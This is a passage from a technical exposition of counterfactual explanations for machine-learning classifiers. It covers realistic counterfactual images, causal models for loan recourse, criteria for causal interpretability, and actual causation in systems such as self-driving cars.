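According to Altmeyer and colleagues, Freiesleben (2022) treats adversarial examples as counterfactual inputs that the model gets wrong. The photograph with the grass repainted as sand is an adversarial example by this test, because it still shows a cow but the model labels it "horse". Yet it explains the original label better than almost any other picture would. The test also requires a correct answer to compare the output with, and nobody can say whether a bank should lend to an applicant who doesn't exist.

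Altmeyer and colleagues instead count an altered input as adversarial as long as no single feature has changed by more than a set amount. This fits the usual idea that an adversarial change is one people can't see, and it classifies the sand example correctly. However, it makes the difference one of degree, and the threshold depends on human eyesight, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

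Neither proposal identifies a mathematical difference between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, and there probably isn't one. An adversarial example is valid, may be minimal, and correctly shows something that the output depends on. It fails as an explanation because nobody can put the change into words or use it to predict what the classifier will do with the next photograph. It may still be the most important finding for an engineer, because it shows that the classifier responds to patterns people don't see.

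### Keeping the search among realistic pictures

Setting 150,528 pixel values at random produces static. Real photographs occupy a tiny, structured part of the space, called the data manifold. Moving the cow's head, the sun or the camera turns one photograph of a cow into another. Even if there were 1,000 independent ways to do this, on average only 0.7% of the squared length of a random step would lie along them. The rest would lead away from anything a camera could record. Training photographs hardly vary in those other directions, so training does little to determine how the classifier responds to them. The classifier still labels images changed in those directions, but the labels may have little to do with cows.

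A generative model, which learns from examples to produce new data like them, can keep the search on the manifold. An autoencoder is the simplest kind to use. It consists of two networks, an encoder that turns a photograph into a short list of numbers, say 100, and a decoder that turns the list back into a photograph. Training adjusts both until the output resembles the input. Since everything has to pass through 100 numbers, they come to represent the main ways in which the training photographs differ. An explainer can then search as follows:

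1. Encode the photograph.
2. Change the 100 numbers slightly, in the direction that moves the classifier's output towards the target.
3. Decode them and run the classifier on the resulting picture.
4. Repeat until the label changes, with a penalty for straying too far from the original.

The search changes a picture's code instead of its pixels, so it can return only pictures that the decoder can produce. REVISE, a 2019 method that Altmeyer and colleagues test, works this way. It uses a variational autoencoder, whose training arranges the codes so that points between them decode to reasonable pictures.

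Diffusion models draw sharper pictures. To train one, researchers mix a photograph x with random noise ε,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so that the photograph gradually disappears. A network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To produce a picture, one starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. Several methods for counterfactual pictures steer these steps with the classifier's gradient, which means tracing the gradient back through the diffusion model again and again. On a powerful graphics processor, they make one picture in 30 to 50 seconds.

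Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, avoid the gradient altogether. Their method, DiDAE, starts from a foundation model, a network that someone has trained on very broad data for others to build on. It turns the photograph into a list of numbers z, its representation. A dictionary supplies directions v_k in the space of representations, ideally one for each property, such as hair colour. The method also works out which noise the diffusion model would have to start from to reproduce this photograph when given z. That noise carries what z leaves out, such as the exact pose and texture. The edit is then a single sum,

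z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) v_k,

where c_k measures how much of property k the photograph has, and c′_k is the highest or lowest value found in a set of real photographs. Running the diffusion model from the same noise, but with z′ in place of z, gives the counterfactual picture. For faces this takes about a fourteenth of a second. Limiting c′_k to observed values helps with realism but doesn't guarantee it, because an unusual combination of ordinary values can still be unrealistic.

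### What the generator adds

A picture made in this way depends on two models, the classifier and the generator, and the viewer sees only the result. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup. When an older kind of generator moves a face across the boundary to "blond", it changes hair, sex and makeup together. The viewer can't tell which of them the classifier responded to, because they occur together in the generator's training data. DiDAE separates them better, but it can show only the properties in its dictionary.

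Sometimes the generator changes far more of an image than the explanation method specified. On photographs of railway vehicles, DiDAE found that a classifier used rail tracks as a sign of a freight car. Edits meant to add tracks often recomposed the whole scene, and many left no car in it. The classifier labelled the empty track "freight car", which is informative about the classifier, but these edits were not minimal changes to the photographs.

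Worse, the generator may hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose the classifier outputs "horse" whenever a faint pattern appears in the pixels. No real photograph contains the pattern, so the generator can't produce it. The search instead turns a picture of a cow into a realistic horse, and people conclude that the classifier recognises horses by their shape. Altmeyer (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, argues that a narrow pursuit of realism can mislead people in this way into trusting systems they shouldn't.

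There is also a good case for restricting counterfactuals to realistic inputs. A refused loan applicant needs a counterfactual that describes a record somebody could have, and a classifier used only on real photographs may never encounter the faint pattern. The case is weaker when someone might attack the system, or when the explanation is meant to find its faults. An auditor who sees only realistic counterfactuals will miss the faults that only unrealistic inputs reveal.

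Altmeyer's alternative is to let the classifier decide how realistic its counterfactuals look. ECCCo, a search method that he and others published in 2024, adds a penalty based on the "energy" of an input x for a class y,

E(x, y) = −M(x)[y],

where M(x)[y] is the classifier's raw score for that class before it converts scores to probabilities. Low energy means that x is typical of the class by the classifier's own lights. The search therefore looks for an input that the classifier scores as a strong example of "horse", with no second model to make it presentable. If the result looks like a horse, the credit belongs to the classifier. If it looks like static, so does the blame.

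This idea of faithfulness is narrower than the one used so far. A counterfactual is faithful in this sense if it matches the inputs that the classifier associates with a class. An adversarial example may fail this test even though it correctly shows something about what the output depends on. An ordinary classifier also may not represent what a typical horse looks like, since it is trained only to tell horses from other things.

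### Training the model to have realistic counterfactuals

If the classifier causes unrealistic counterfactuals, one can try to change the classifier. In counterfactual training, Altmeyer and colleagues repeatedly pick some training examples, choose another class for each at random, and search for counterfactual inputs while the network is still learning. Besides training the network to label its examples correctly, they train it to give real examples of the target class lower energy and the counterfactuals higher energy, so that later searches end nearer to real data. They also train it to keep the original label for inputs from the early stages of each search, where no feature has moved far. These inputs serve as adversarial examples without a separate search. A further penalty keeps the energies from growing out of control.

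They compared the results with conventional training on nine datasets. Their main measure of realism is the average distance from a counterfactual input to real examples of the target class. They also tested searches that could not alter certain features, such as a person's age or the top and bottom rows of an image. The table shows six of the nine datasets, where "cost" is the distance to a valid input under that restriction. The last column is the share of unrestricted searches that reached a valid input.

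| Dataset | Distance to real examples | Cost with protected features | Valid: conventional → counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (synthetic) | 59% lower | 43% lower | 51% → 100% |
| California housing | 11% lower | 44% lower | 100% → 100% |
| Consumer credit (Give Me Some Credit) | 11% lower | 66% lower | 100% → 94% |
| Credit card default | 10% lower | 18% higher | 100% → 72% |
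| Census income | no clear change | no clear change | 99% → 68% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6% lower | 35% higher | 100% → 100% |

The networks also withstood adversarial attacks much better than the conventional ones, usually with little loss of accuracy on ordinary data. But the gains in realism were modest outside the synthetic data, and the only images tested were digits of 784 pixels each, about 1/200 of the numbers in our photograph. A second measure of realism, which compares whole distributions, was too noisy to interpret for the digits. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals for the digits required larger changes because small adversarial changes had been enough to fool the conventional network, and training removed that weakness. If so, the increase partly reflects the improved robustness.

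The results also depended on the search method used during training. ECCCo generally gave the largest improvements. REVISE, which relies on an autoencoder, gave smaller ones and was more likely to make the counterfactuals less realistic. This supports the view that a generator can hide what the network needs to unlearn. However, the main tests of the finished networks also used ECCCo, which may have favoured networks trained with it.

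### Checking a counterfactual picture

Retraining isn't always possible, and someone who has a counterfactual picture of an existing classifier may want to know whether to believe it. Bender and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful one:

- It lies on the data manifold.
- Realistic pictures very close to it also get the new label.
- The change points straight across the classifier's local boundary between the two labels.

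The last condition would not exclude adversarial examples by itself. The invisible change to the linear classifier's input points straight across the boundary, so only the realism requirement rules it out. Taken literally, the two requirements can conflict, because the direction straight across the boundary may lead off the manifold, where a realistic change can't go.

Nobody can test the conditions directly for photographs without a description of the manifold, which doesn't exist, so Bender and colleagues measure substitutes. One is the transfer rate, the share of label changes that also occur in a second classifier trained to imitate the first. The idea is that a pattern that depends on accidents in one network's weights should fail on another.

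Their other main measure is whether the pictures help repair a faulty classifier. They trained classifiers on data in which a misleading cue nearly always accompanied the right answer. In 98% of the training faces, for example, sex predicted whether the hair was blond. A teacher, usually another classifier trained without the misleading cue, then checked the counterfactual pictures. If only the cue had changed, the picture went back into the training data with its original label. The "gain" is how much of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy this closes, as a share of that gap, with each combination of label and cue counted equally. The table compares DiDAE with SCE, the strongest of the earlier gradient-based methods in the tests.

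| Images | Method | Transfer rate | Gain | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | DiDAE | 84% | 77% | 48 |
| Synthetic squares | SCE | 93% | 91% | 0.02 |
| Faces | DiDAE | 83% | 36% | 14 |
| Faces | SCE | 97% | 23% | 0.02 |
| Tissue samples | DiDAE | 62% | 35% | 0.35 |
| Tissue samples | SCE | 79% | 22% | 0.02 |

SCE has the higher transfer rate on all three, yet on faces it often added masks and textures that no real face has. Apparently a meaningless pattern can fool both a classifier and its imitator, so the transfer rate misses some of the examples it was meant to catch. Bender and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to the gain, because a classifier learns nothing from such patterns. But the gain depends on the teacher, and it measures usefulness for one kind of repair rather than faithfulness. The lead on tissue samples is also uncertain, because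 SCE was so slow that they ran it only once on them. They propose a blinded study with human judges but have not yet done it.

One of their simple checks is worth copying. They used a linear approximation of the classifier to predict which edits would change the label, then generated the edited pictures, ran the real classifier on them, and checked whether the intended property had changed. For a classifier that told fireboats from lifeboats, the approximation predicted 309 label changes from a direction automatically named "hertfordshire", but only 4 passed the check. For the direction that adds or removes a jet of water, 92 of 444 passed. They had planted the water jet in the training data as a misleading cue, and it ranked first only when the evidence included the pictures themselves.

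### Removing evidence from sparse data

A large number of dimensions does little harm when most of each input is empty. Suppose a model uses phone location data to predict whether someone in a city is a tourist. Its input records whether the person has been to each of 50,000 places, and one woman has been to 85 of them. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) presents a method for data like this, with words in a document instead of places in a city. The method looks for a set of items present in the input whose removal changes the label, where every item in the set is needed for the change. The explanation might be: "If she had not visited the cathedral and the castle, the model would not have classed her as a tourist."

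The search ignores the other 49,915 places because it can only remove visits that happened. That leaves 85 single visits, 3,570 pairs and 98,770 sets of three to try. If the model adds up a weight for each place, removing the visits with the largest weights first gives the smallest set without trying every combination. For other models, the method removes each visit in turn and continues from the removal that moved the score most. The hardness results cover yes-or-no inputs, and 85 visits have 2^85 subsets, so the search could still fail on some models, though not on one whose decision rests on two or three visits.

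The search also can't return an invisible change. A visit is either in the record or absent, so it can't shrink by 1/255, and an explanation can't consist of tiny changes to thousands of features. Every feature the explanation uses also has a name. The altered record is fairly realistic, because many people have been to 83 places. Photographs have no equivalent of an absent visit, because removing a pixel means replacing it with some colour, and the result depends on the colour chosen.

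Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, extend the approach to decisions in general. They define an explanation as a set of inputs that alters the decision when all of them are changed, but not when only some are. They also show that a feature with a high importance score can have no effect on the decision, which is a reason to prefer such sets to a ranking of features.

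The method works less well when the evidence is spread out. If all 85 visits count equally and the score is far above the threshold, the explanation may list dozens of places and begin to resemble the list of pixels. The method also can't account for missing visits, such as trips to a local dentist that would have marked the woman as a resident. And it removes visits one by one as though they were unrelated, although a person who had never seen the cathedral might well have skipped the café across the square.

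## Putting knowledge of the world into a causal model of the inputs

If we remove the cathedral from a tourist's record and leave in the café across the square, the resulting record could exist but probably doesn't. Other changes of this kind produce impossible records. Suppose a bank's model uses age and years of work experience, and a search raises a 27-year-old's experience from 5 years to 25 without changing her age. She would have started work at age two. The model still returns an output for this record, but its training data contained nothing like it, and no applicant could submit it.

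Restricting the search to realistic inputs would exclude this record, but it would not show which features change when another one does, because a correlation has no direction. Getting older tends to bring experience, but more experience doesn't make anyone older. A causal graph records the direction, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows. Intervening on a variable can change its descendants but leaves all other variables unchanged.

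### The loan with an equation for savings

Our loan applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 2, in units of $10,000, and the bank requires a total of 7. If her savings stay the same, her income has to rise by 2. But suppose people save part of what they earn, so that

savings = 0.25 × income + noise.

The graph has one arrow, from income to savings. Pearl's three steps now give a different answer. Her noise term is 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 1.25, which stands for everything else that affects her savings, such as thrift or an inheritance. If we set her income to 3 + r and keep the noise fixed, her savings become 2 + 0.25r and her total becomes 5 + 1.25r. The total reaches 7 when r = 1.6. An income of $46,000 is enough, because her savings also rise by $4,000.

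Raising her savings directly brings no such bonus. The arrow runs from income to savings, so an extra deposit leaves her income at 3, and she still needs the full 2.

The old answer is still true of the bank's model, which would approve a record with an income of 5 and savings of 2. To get that record, though, she would have to make two interventions instead of one, by earning 2 more and by getting rid of the 0.5 she would normally save from it. Keeping savings fixed still suits one of the aims of Wachter and colleagues, helping people find mistakes in their records. It is less suited to another, telling people what to change to get a better result next time.

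### Recourse as intervention

Recourse means the actions by which a person can get an unfavourable decision reversed. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a nearest counterfactual input describes where a person has to get to but not how to get there. They replace the search for the nearest record with a search for the cheapest intervention:

min over A: cost(A; x), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x).

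Here h is the bank's model, A is a set of interventions, and x_A is the record that results when this person carries them out, including all downstream effects. The cost includes only the interventions themselves, not their downstream effects.

In one loan example, the applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. A search that ignores the effect of salary on the balance returns a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. If people save 30% of their salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the extra $10,000 in salary also adds $3,000 to the balance.

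Ignoring causes can also lead to advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers choosing where to put a rice paddy to improve their harvest. A counterfactual explanation might recommend higher ground, assuming everything else stays the same. But the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so the predicted harvest may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to work in general only if the changed features have no descendants in the causal model.

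Their own method requires that somebody know every equation, that there be no hidden common causes, and that each record correspond to exactly one setting of the noise. The equations and the bank's model must also stay the same between the refusal and the next application. Our applicant's equation also leaves out the delay between her pay rise and the extra $4,000 appearing in her account.

*Counterfactual Explanations as Interventions in Latent Space* (Crupi, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2021) introduces CEILS, which reuses existing search methods to search over the noise variables. The causal model then turns each setting of the noise into a record. Our applicant's noise values are u₁ = 3 for income, which has no causes in the graph, and u₂ = 1.25 for savings. The bank approves when 1.25u₁ + u₂ is at least 7. Under summed absolute distance, every way of splitting the missing 2 between income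 and savings used to tie. Now the single nearest approval raises income by 1.6 and leaves u₂ unchanged, because each extra dollar of income counts for $1.25.

### What an expert supplies and what data can add

The equation for savings was simply assumed in this example. In practice, an expert has to choose the variables, draw the arrows, and decide what form the equations take. The expert also lists the forbidden changes. Crupi and colleagues distinguish features that cannot change, such as date of birth, from those that change only indirectly, such as a credit score, and those that a person can act on, such as income. A change can be forbidden even if it produces a realistic input. For example, a 40-year-old applicant cannot become 25, even though many real applicants are 25.

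Data can supply much of the rest. If the expert has drawn the arrow from income to savings and assumes a linear relationship with noise that is independent of income, the records of many customers will give the slope of 0.25 and the spread of the noise.

The records may not show whether the arrow from income to savings is correct. If income and savings have a joint bell-shaped distribution, an equation that derives income from savings fits the records equally well. With the arrow reversed, a pay rise does not increase savings, and our applicant needs to earn the full 2 more. Perhaps, instead, careful people both earn more and save more, and a pay rise by itself adds only 0.1 to savings for each 1 of income. If our applicant then followed the advice to earn 1.6 more, her total would be 6.76 and the bank would refuse her again.

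One can also try to learn the arrows from data. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, learn a graph that contains a network's prediction alongside interpretable features. The graph may show which features are possible causes of the prediction and which merely accompany it. The method has to allow for hidden common causes, because an interpretable feature and the prediction can share one. For example, a good mood may produce both a smile and some other detail of the face, and the network may be responding to the other detail. The pixels of a photograph can't share a hidden cause with the network's output in this way, because they determine the output completely.

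### Keeping the laws and changing the background

An intervention that sets our applicant's savings to 4 replaces the equation for savings and leaves the noise unchanged, so the money appears in her account whatever she earns. People often reason differently, and might conclude that if she had savings of 4, she would probably have earned more too. Philosophers call this backtracking, because it revises earlier conditions to account for a later difference. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) defines it for structural causal models by keeping all the equations and changing the noise.

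Many changes to the noise would give our applicant savings of 4. Her savings noise could have been 3.25 instead of 1.25, with the same income, making her total 7. Or her income could have been 11, with the same savings noise, making her total 15. If we choose the smallest change to the two noise values by straight-line distance, her income is about 3.47 and her total is about 7.47. Somebody has to decide which background changes count as small, so we again face Lewis's problem of ranking possible worlds.

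The choice between the two kinds of counterfactual can also change what counts as a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits first. If we intervene to stop Billy, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle. But if the nearest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither child throws, the bottle survives there, and Billy's throw counts as a cause. Lewis's approach allows this under some rankings of the worlds.

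Backtracking is a poor guide for someone deciding what to do, because a person who borrows money to raise her savings does not get a higher income by doing so. It is better suited to asking how a different outcome could have come about. The ordinary search for a counterfactual input already works this way, keeping the model's function fixed and looking for a different input that would have led to the other output. CEILS takes the same idea one step further back, to the noise behind the input.

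### Networks as the equations for pictures

A causal graph for a photograph needs to connect concepts, which are properties that people have a word for, such as a smile, because arrows between pixels would be useless. Its last equation produces the picture from the concepts and noise, which covers the pose, the lighting and everything else the concepts leave out. Nobody can write that equation by hand, so Pawlowski and colleagues, in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, use neural networks as the equations and train them on data.

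Pearl's three steps then show how a photograph would have looked without the smile, as they did for the cow on sand. A generator without a causal graph may change features together only because they occur together in the training photographs. With a causal graph, removing the smile can lower the cheekbones, since smiling raises them, but it does not change the person's gender, even if women smile more often in the training photographs.

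*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement as three parts: a causal model of the concepts, a mapping from concepts and noise to pictures, and the unchanged classifier. It warns against confusing the classifier's output with the property it predicts, since a photograph causes the output "smiling" without causing anyone to smile. The paper also describes earlier work that generates the pictures with a diffusion model or a generative adversarial network, and learns the equations under simplifying assumptions such as additive noise.

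Such assumptions matter because two sets of equations can produce the same range of realistic faces but give different predictions of how this particular man would have looked without his smile. No photograph of him at that moment without the smile exists to check the predictions against, so realistic pictures alone can't show that the equations are right.

### When data can answer a question about the world

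Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, turn this difficulty into a definition. They consider questions such as whether a classifier would still have labelled a man "attractive" if he had not smiled. In symbols, this is

P(Ŷ_{S=0} = 1 | X = x),

where X is the photograph, S is the smile and Ŷ is the classifier's output. What they call a model includes both the equations that produce the face and its photograph and the classifier that labels it. A class of models is causally interpretable for a question if any two models in it that agree on all the observable data also agree on the answer. "Observable data" means the joint distribution of the features, the photographs and the outputs.

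Hwang and colleagues prove that classifiers that work from pixels are never causally interpretable for questions of this kind. To add detail to their example, suppose a good mood always makes people smile and brightens their eyes. One classifier outputs "attractive" when it detects a smile, and another when it detects bright eyes, so the two agree on every photograph. Now suppose a smiling man in one of the photographs had been in the same good mood, but somebody had stopped him from smiling. Only the first classifier would have changed its output.

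This seems to conflict with the fact that anyone can run a network on an altered photograph. The conflict disappears if we split the answer into two factors, as their proof does:

P(Ŷ_{S=0} = 1 | x) = Σ over x′ of P(Ŷ = 1 | x′) × P(X_{S=0} = x′ | x).

The first factor is the network's output for a given photograph x′, which we can find by running the network. The second is the probability that x′ is the photograph we would have had if the man had not smiled. This probability depends on moods, muscles and cameras, and the data don't determine it. The theorem therefore concerns the claim that the label would have changed if the man had not smiled. We can still check whether editing particular pixels changes the label by running the network on the edited photograph.

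One might hope to avoid the problem by giving the classifier a list of concepts instead of pixels. Hwang and colleagues show that this is not enough. In their example, 60% of smiling people and 30% of the others have high cheekbones, and the classifier outputs "attractive" if a person smiles or has high cheekbones. The photograph shows a smiling man with high cheekbones. Without the smile, the output depends entirely on whether his cheekbones would still have been high. Two sets of equations fit the data:

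- In the first, one noise variable decides whether a person has high cheekbones when smiling, and a separate, independent one decides it when not smiling. His high cheekbones in the photograph tell us nothing about the second variable, so the answer is 0.3.
- In the second, 60% of people have a face that allows high cheekbones. These people have them whenever they smile, and half of them also have them when they don't. This gives the same 60% and 30%. But the photograph now shows that the man has such a face, so the answer is 0.5.

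In a technical report of May 2025, Hwang and colleagues gave the first answer as 0.2, but the equations give 0.3, which is the figure in the October version. With either figure, the two answers disagree because, as in the example of the doctor and the two treatments, the data don't show how the noise enters the equations.

### The criterion and its cost

Hwang and colleagues then prove exactly when the problem goes away. Let W be the features that the question changes and T the features that the classifier uses. The class is causally interpretable for the question if and only if

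T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W),

where ND(W) contains the features that are not descendants of anything in W. In other words, the classifier may use the features in question and anything they don't affect. For the question about the smile, it may use smile and gender but not cheekbones.

This is because we know every input to the classifier. The question specifies the values of W, and the non-descendants keep the values they had. To find the answer, we read the features from the photograph, overwrite the ones in question, and run the classifier. Changing one feature and freezing the rest, which gave wrong answers for income and savings, is therefore correct as long as the classifier uses no feature that the change would affect.

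By this criterion, our bank's model is not causally interpretable for a question about income, because it uses savings. We still got an answer, an income rise of 1.6, because we assumed a particular equation with additive noise. Hwang and colleagues assume nothing about the form of the equations. Their impossibility results show the limits of what one can learn from a graph and data alone, so an expert who knows more can answer more questions.

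Applying the criterion requires knowing only the descendants of the features in question, not the whole graph. The criterion also gives a unique largest set of permitted features for any list of questions. But adding a question can shrink this set, and adding a feature can rule out questions. For a classifier that uses gender, smile and cheekbones, the criterion allows a question about changing the smile and cheekbones together, since the question sets both, but not one about changing the smile alone, since that would also change the cheekbones. The paper's list for this classifier includes changing gender and smile together, which the criterion rules out for the same reason. If a classifier uses only gender, the criterion allows every question about smiles, but the answer is always that the smile makes no difference.

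To measure the error, they made 60,000 pictures of coloured handwritten digits, some with a bar across the top. Whether the digit is high (5 to 9) or low (0 to 4) affects whether there is a bar. Colour is correlated with the digit but affects nothing else in the graph. The correct label depends on all three, and a random 10% of labels are flipped. They trained four classifiers on different sets of features and compared the estimated answers with the true ones, which they could calculate because they had written the equations. The accuracy column gives the best accuracy those equations allow, not the measured accuracy.

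| Features used | Best possible accuracy | "What if the digit had been different?" | "What if the colour had been different?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar, digit, colour | 90% | wrong | right |
| Digit, colour | about 85% | right | right |
| Bar, digit | about 73% | wrong | right |
| Digit | about 69% | right | right |

The estimates were wrong where the theory predicts they would be. Being able to answer the question about the digit lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points here, but this figure depends on the invented equations. The loss would be larger wherever most of the useful information lies downstream of the feature in question. For example, a bank that wanted to answer questions about income would have to ignore savings and probably many other features.

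A second test gave a similar result with a different graph, in which the bar affected the colour and both affected the digit that the classifier had to predict. A classifier that used only the bar gave correct answers about changing the bar, and one that also used colour did not.

The test on real photographs is weaker evidence. Hwang and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "attractive". They assumed that smiling affects the cheekbones and whether the mouth is open. Their classifier, which used only smile and gender, consistently gave higher attractiveness when they changed the smile to "present". Classifiers that also used cheekbones, or cheekbones and an open mouth, often did not. They note that the first result agrees with common sense, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The consistency also follows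 partly from the classifier's form, because a linear classifier with these two inputs has to move its score in the same direction for everyone who starts to smile. They acknowledge that the true answers for these faces are unknown.

The theorem also does not fully describe a working system, because it concerns a person's true features, while the classifier receives another network's estimates of them. Hwang and colleagues point out that errors in these estimates carry over into the answers. For example, if that network estimates gender partly from the smile, a real change to the smile would also alter the estimated gender, and the calculation would miss this second change.

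### Working with a graph that may be wrong

This approach depends on a graph that somebody drew, and experts may disagree about it. An explanation based on the wrong graph can be worse than one that ignores causes, since our applicant could follow the advice to earn 1.6 more and still fail. Having to know only the descendants of one feature reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. For example, the CelebA test would mean something else if smiling also affected how old a person looks and the classifier used apparent age.

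One response is to calculate a range of answers instead of a single one. Bjøru and colleagues do this for partially specified causal models, which leave open the distribution of the noise and, in their most general form, the equations too. The range covers the answers from every fully specified model that fits the data. Their explanations use the probability of sufficiency, the probability that changing a feature would have been enough to change the output.

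The smiling man shows how this works. Let p be the share of people whose cheekbones would be high both with and without a smile. It can't exceed 30%, the share who have high cheekbones without one, and it could be as low as zero given the data. Of the 60% who have high cheekbones when smiling, the share who would still have them without the smile is p/0.6, which lies between 0 and 0.5. The probability that removing the smile would have been enough to change the output is therefore between 50% and 100%. Hwang and colleagues conclude only that this classifier is not causally interpretable, and they would conclude the same if the range ran from 50% to 51%. The range is more useful because it shows how uncertain the probability is.

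A little expert knowledge can narrow this range, even if the expert doesn't write any equations. Suppose an anatomist confirms that smiling never lowers anyone's cheekbones. Then everyone who has high cheekbones without a smile also has them with one, so p is exactly 30% and the probability is exactly 50%. The first set of equations in the example breaks this rule, because 12% of people in it have high cheekbones only when they are not smiling.

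Crupi and colleagues describe later work by Karimi and others that replaces exact equations with probabilistic models, or estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. These methods need less causal knowledge, but an action that works on average for similar people may fail for her.

Bjøru and colleagues still take the arrows as given and assume no hidden common causes when they calculate their ranges. If the arrows are also in doubt, one can repeat the calculation for each graph that the experts consider possible. Our applicant needs $16,000 more income if a pay rise increases savings at the full rate of 0.25, about $18,000 if the rate is really 0.1, and $20,000 if it has no effect. A bank that cannot tell which is right could advise her to earn $20,000 more, which is enough in all three cases. This is also the answer we got by keeping her savings fixed, but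 it isn't always enough. If the better job is in an expensive city, and each extra dollar of income reduces her savings by 50 cents, she needs $40,000 more.

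## Causal models of systems built from several complex components

The arrow from income to savings was a guess about how people behave, but engineers know most of the arrows in a machine because they built the connections the arrows represent. This makes it easier to draw a causal model of a whole system, such as a car, in which a neural network is one component among several. With this model, we can return to the question from the farm gate example of which component caused the system's behaviour.

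### Turning a design into a causal model

Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, a neural network that reads camera pictures and a simpler program that reads radar echoes, and either one can trigger the brake. The causal model has a variable for each component's output, and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds into another. The brake's specification gives its equation:

brake = camera or radar.

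A causal model can include a network as a component even if nobody understands how the network works. No specification gives the network's output for every picture, but running the network computes that output, so the network itself can serve as the equation for it.

Engineers have often already drawn a diagram close to this model. A fault tree, for example, shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. *Actual Causality Canvas*, by Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues, describes a framework for turning such diagrams into causal models.

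The model covers everything the car could do, and the logs record what it did on one occasion. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that collided near Überlingen. Recordings showed that the air traffic controller had alerted one crew to traffic but given the wrong direction, so the variable "air traffic control correctly alerts crew" is set to "false". Once the background variables have been set from the logs, the equations determine the values of the other variables.

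### Two detectors and one brake

Suppose a car brakes when either its camera or its radar detects a pedestrian, and both detect one. Under the but-for test used in law, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Either detection alone would have triggered the brake, so neither counts as a cause under this test, even though the car braked because a pedestrian was detected. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

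Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. In the version that Ibrahim and colleagues give, a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. If the events had gone differently, while some of the other variables (possibly none) kept the values they actually had, the outcome would not have happened.
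3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The camera's detection alone fails the second condition, because the radar would still trigger the brake without it. The radar's detection fails for the same reason. The two detections together meet the condition, so under this definition they form one cause with two parts. Earlier versions of the definition by Halpern and Pearl also let us set other variables to values they did not actually have, subject to further conditions. We can then suppose that the radar had missed the pedestrian, in which case braking depends on the camera's detection. Under those versions, each detection is a cause by itself.

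The second condition may seem an odd thing to require, but it earns its place when one component backs up another. Suppose we rewire the car so that the radar program brakes only if the planner, which follows the camera, has not:

planner brakes = camera
backup brakes = radar and not planner brakes
brake = planner brakes or backup brakes.

Both detectors again fire, the planner brakes, and the backup stays idle. The but-for test still yields no cause, since the backup would have taken over without the camera's detection. The second condition lets us keep the backup idle, as it actually was, while we remove the camera's detection. The car then does not brake, so the camera's detection is a cause. The radar's detection is not, which seems right because it never reached the brake. The example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks has the same structure.

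### What the definition leaves open

The versions give different answers about whether our first car's braking had one cause or two, and no experiment on the car could settle the question. Kacianka (2021) notes in *Designing Accountable Systems* that Halpern discusses several incompatible notions of actual causation, and that other researchers doubt whether a single definition is useful.

The result also depends on the model. Suppose the camera's signal reached the brake 20 milliseconds before the radar's. The two signals are a joint cause in a model that leaves out timing, but only the camera's signal is a cause if the modeller adds an equation by which the earlier signal blocks the later one. Ibrahim and colleagues think researchers have paid too little attention to such priorities and ask modellers to include them explicitly. Priorities can come from the order of events or from the design,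 as when a drone's remote control overrides its autopilot.

Changing one equation in a causal model can change which events count as causes. In 2018 a self-driving test car developed by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dimly lit road in Arizona. The software had repeatedly misclassified her, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Kacianka models the crash with yes-or-no variables. The car takes evasive action if the software, the driver or the emergency brake built by Volvo triggers it, and otherwise it hits her. None of the three did, and changing any one of them would have prevented the crash, so the but-for test works here and identifies three causes. If the car were designed to give the driver no control, changing what the driver did would make no difference, and only two causes would remain.

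Whether Volvo counts as a cause depends on the equation for its brake. In Kacianka's model, the brake works if Volvo has enabled it and Uber's software is not acting. But Volvo said Uber had switched the brake off to test its own software. If the equation instead keeps the brake off whatever Volvo does, Volvo is no longer a cause.

Finding a cause does not establish blame either. Kacianka counts someone as responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened had they acted normally, but the equations do not define normal behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an extension that gives each cause a degree of responsibility. Each of our two detectors would get one half, but this measures how many other things would have had to change, not whether anyone did wrong.

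### Explanations from a behaviour tree

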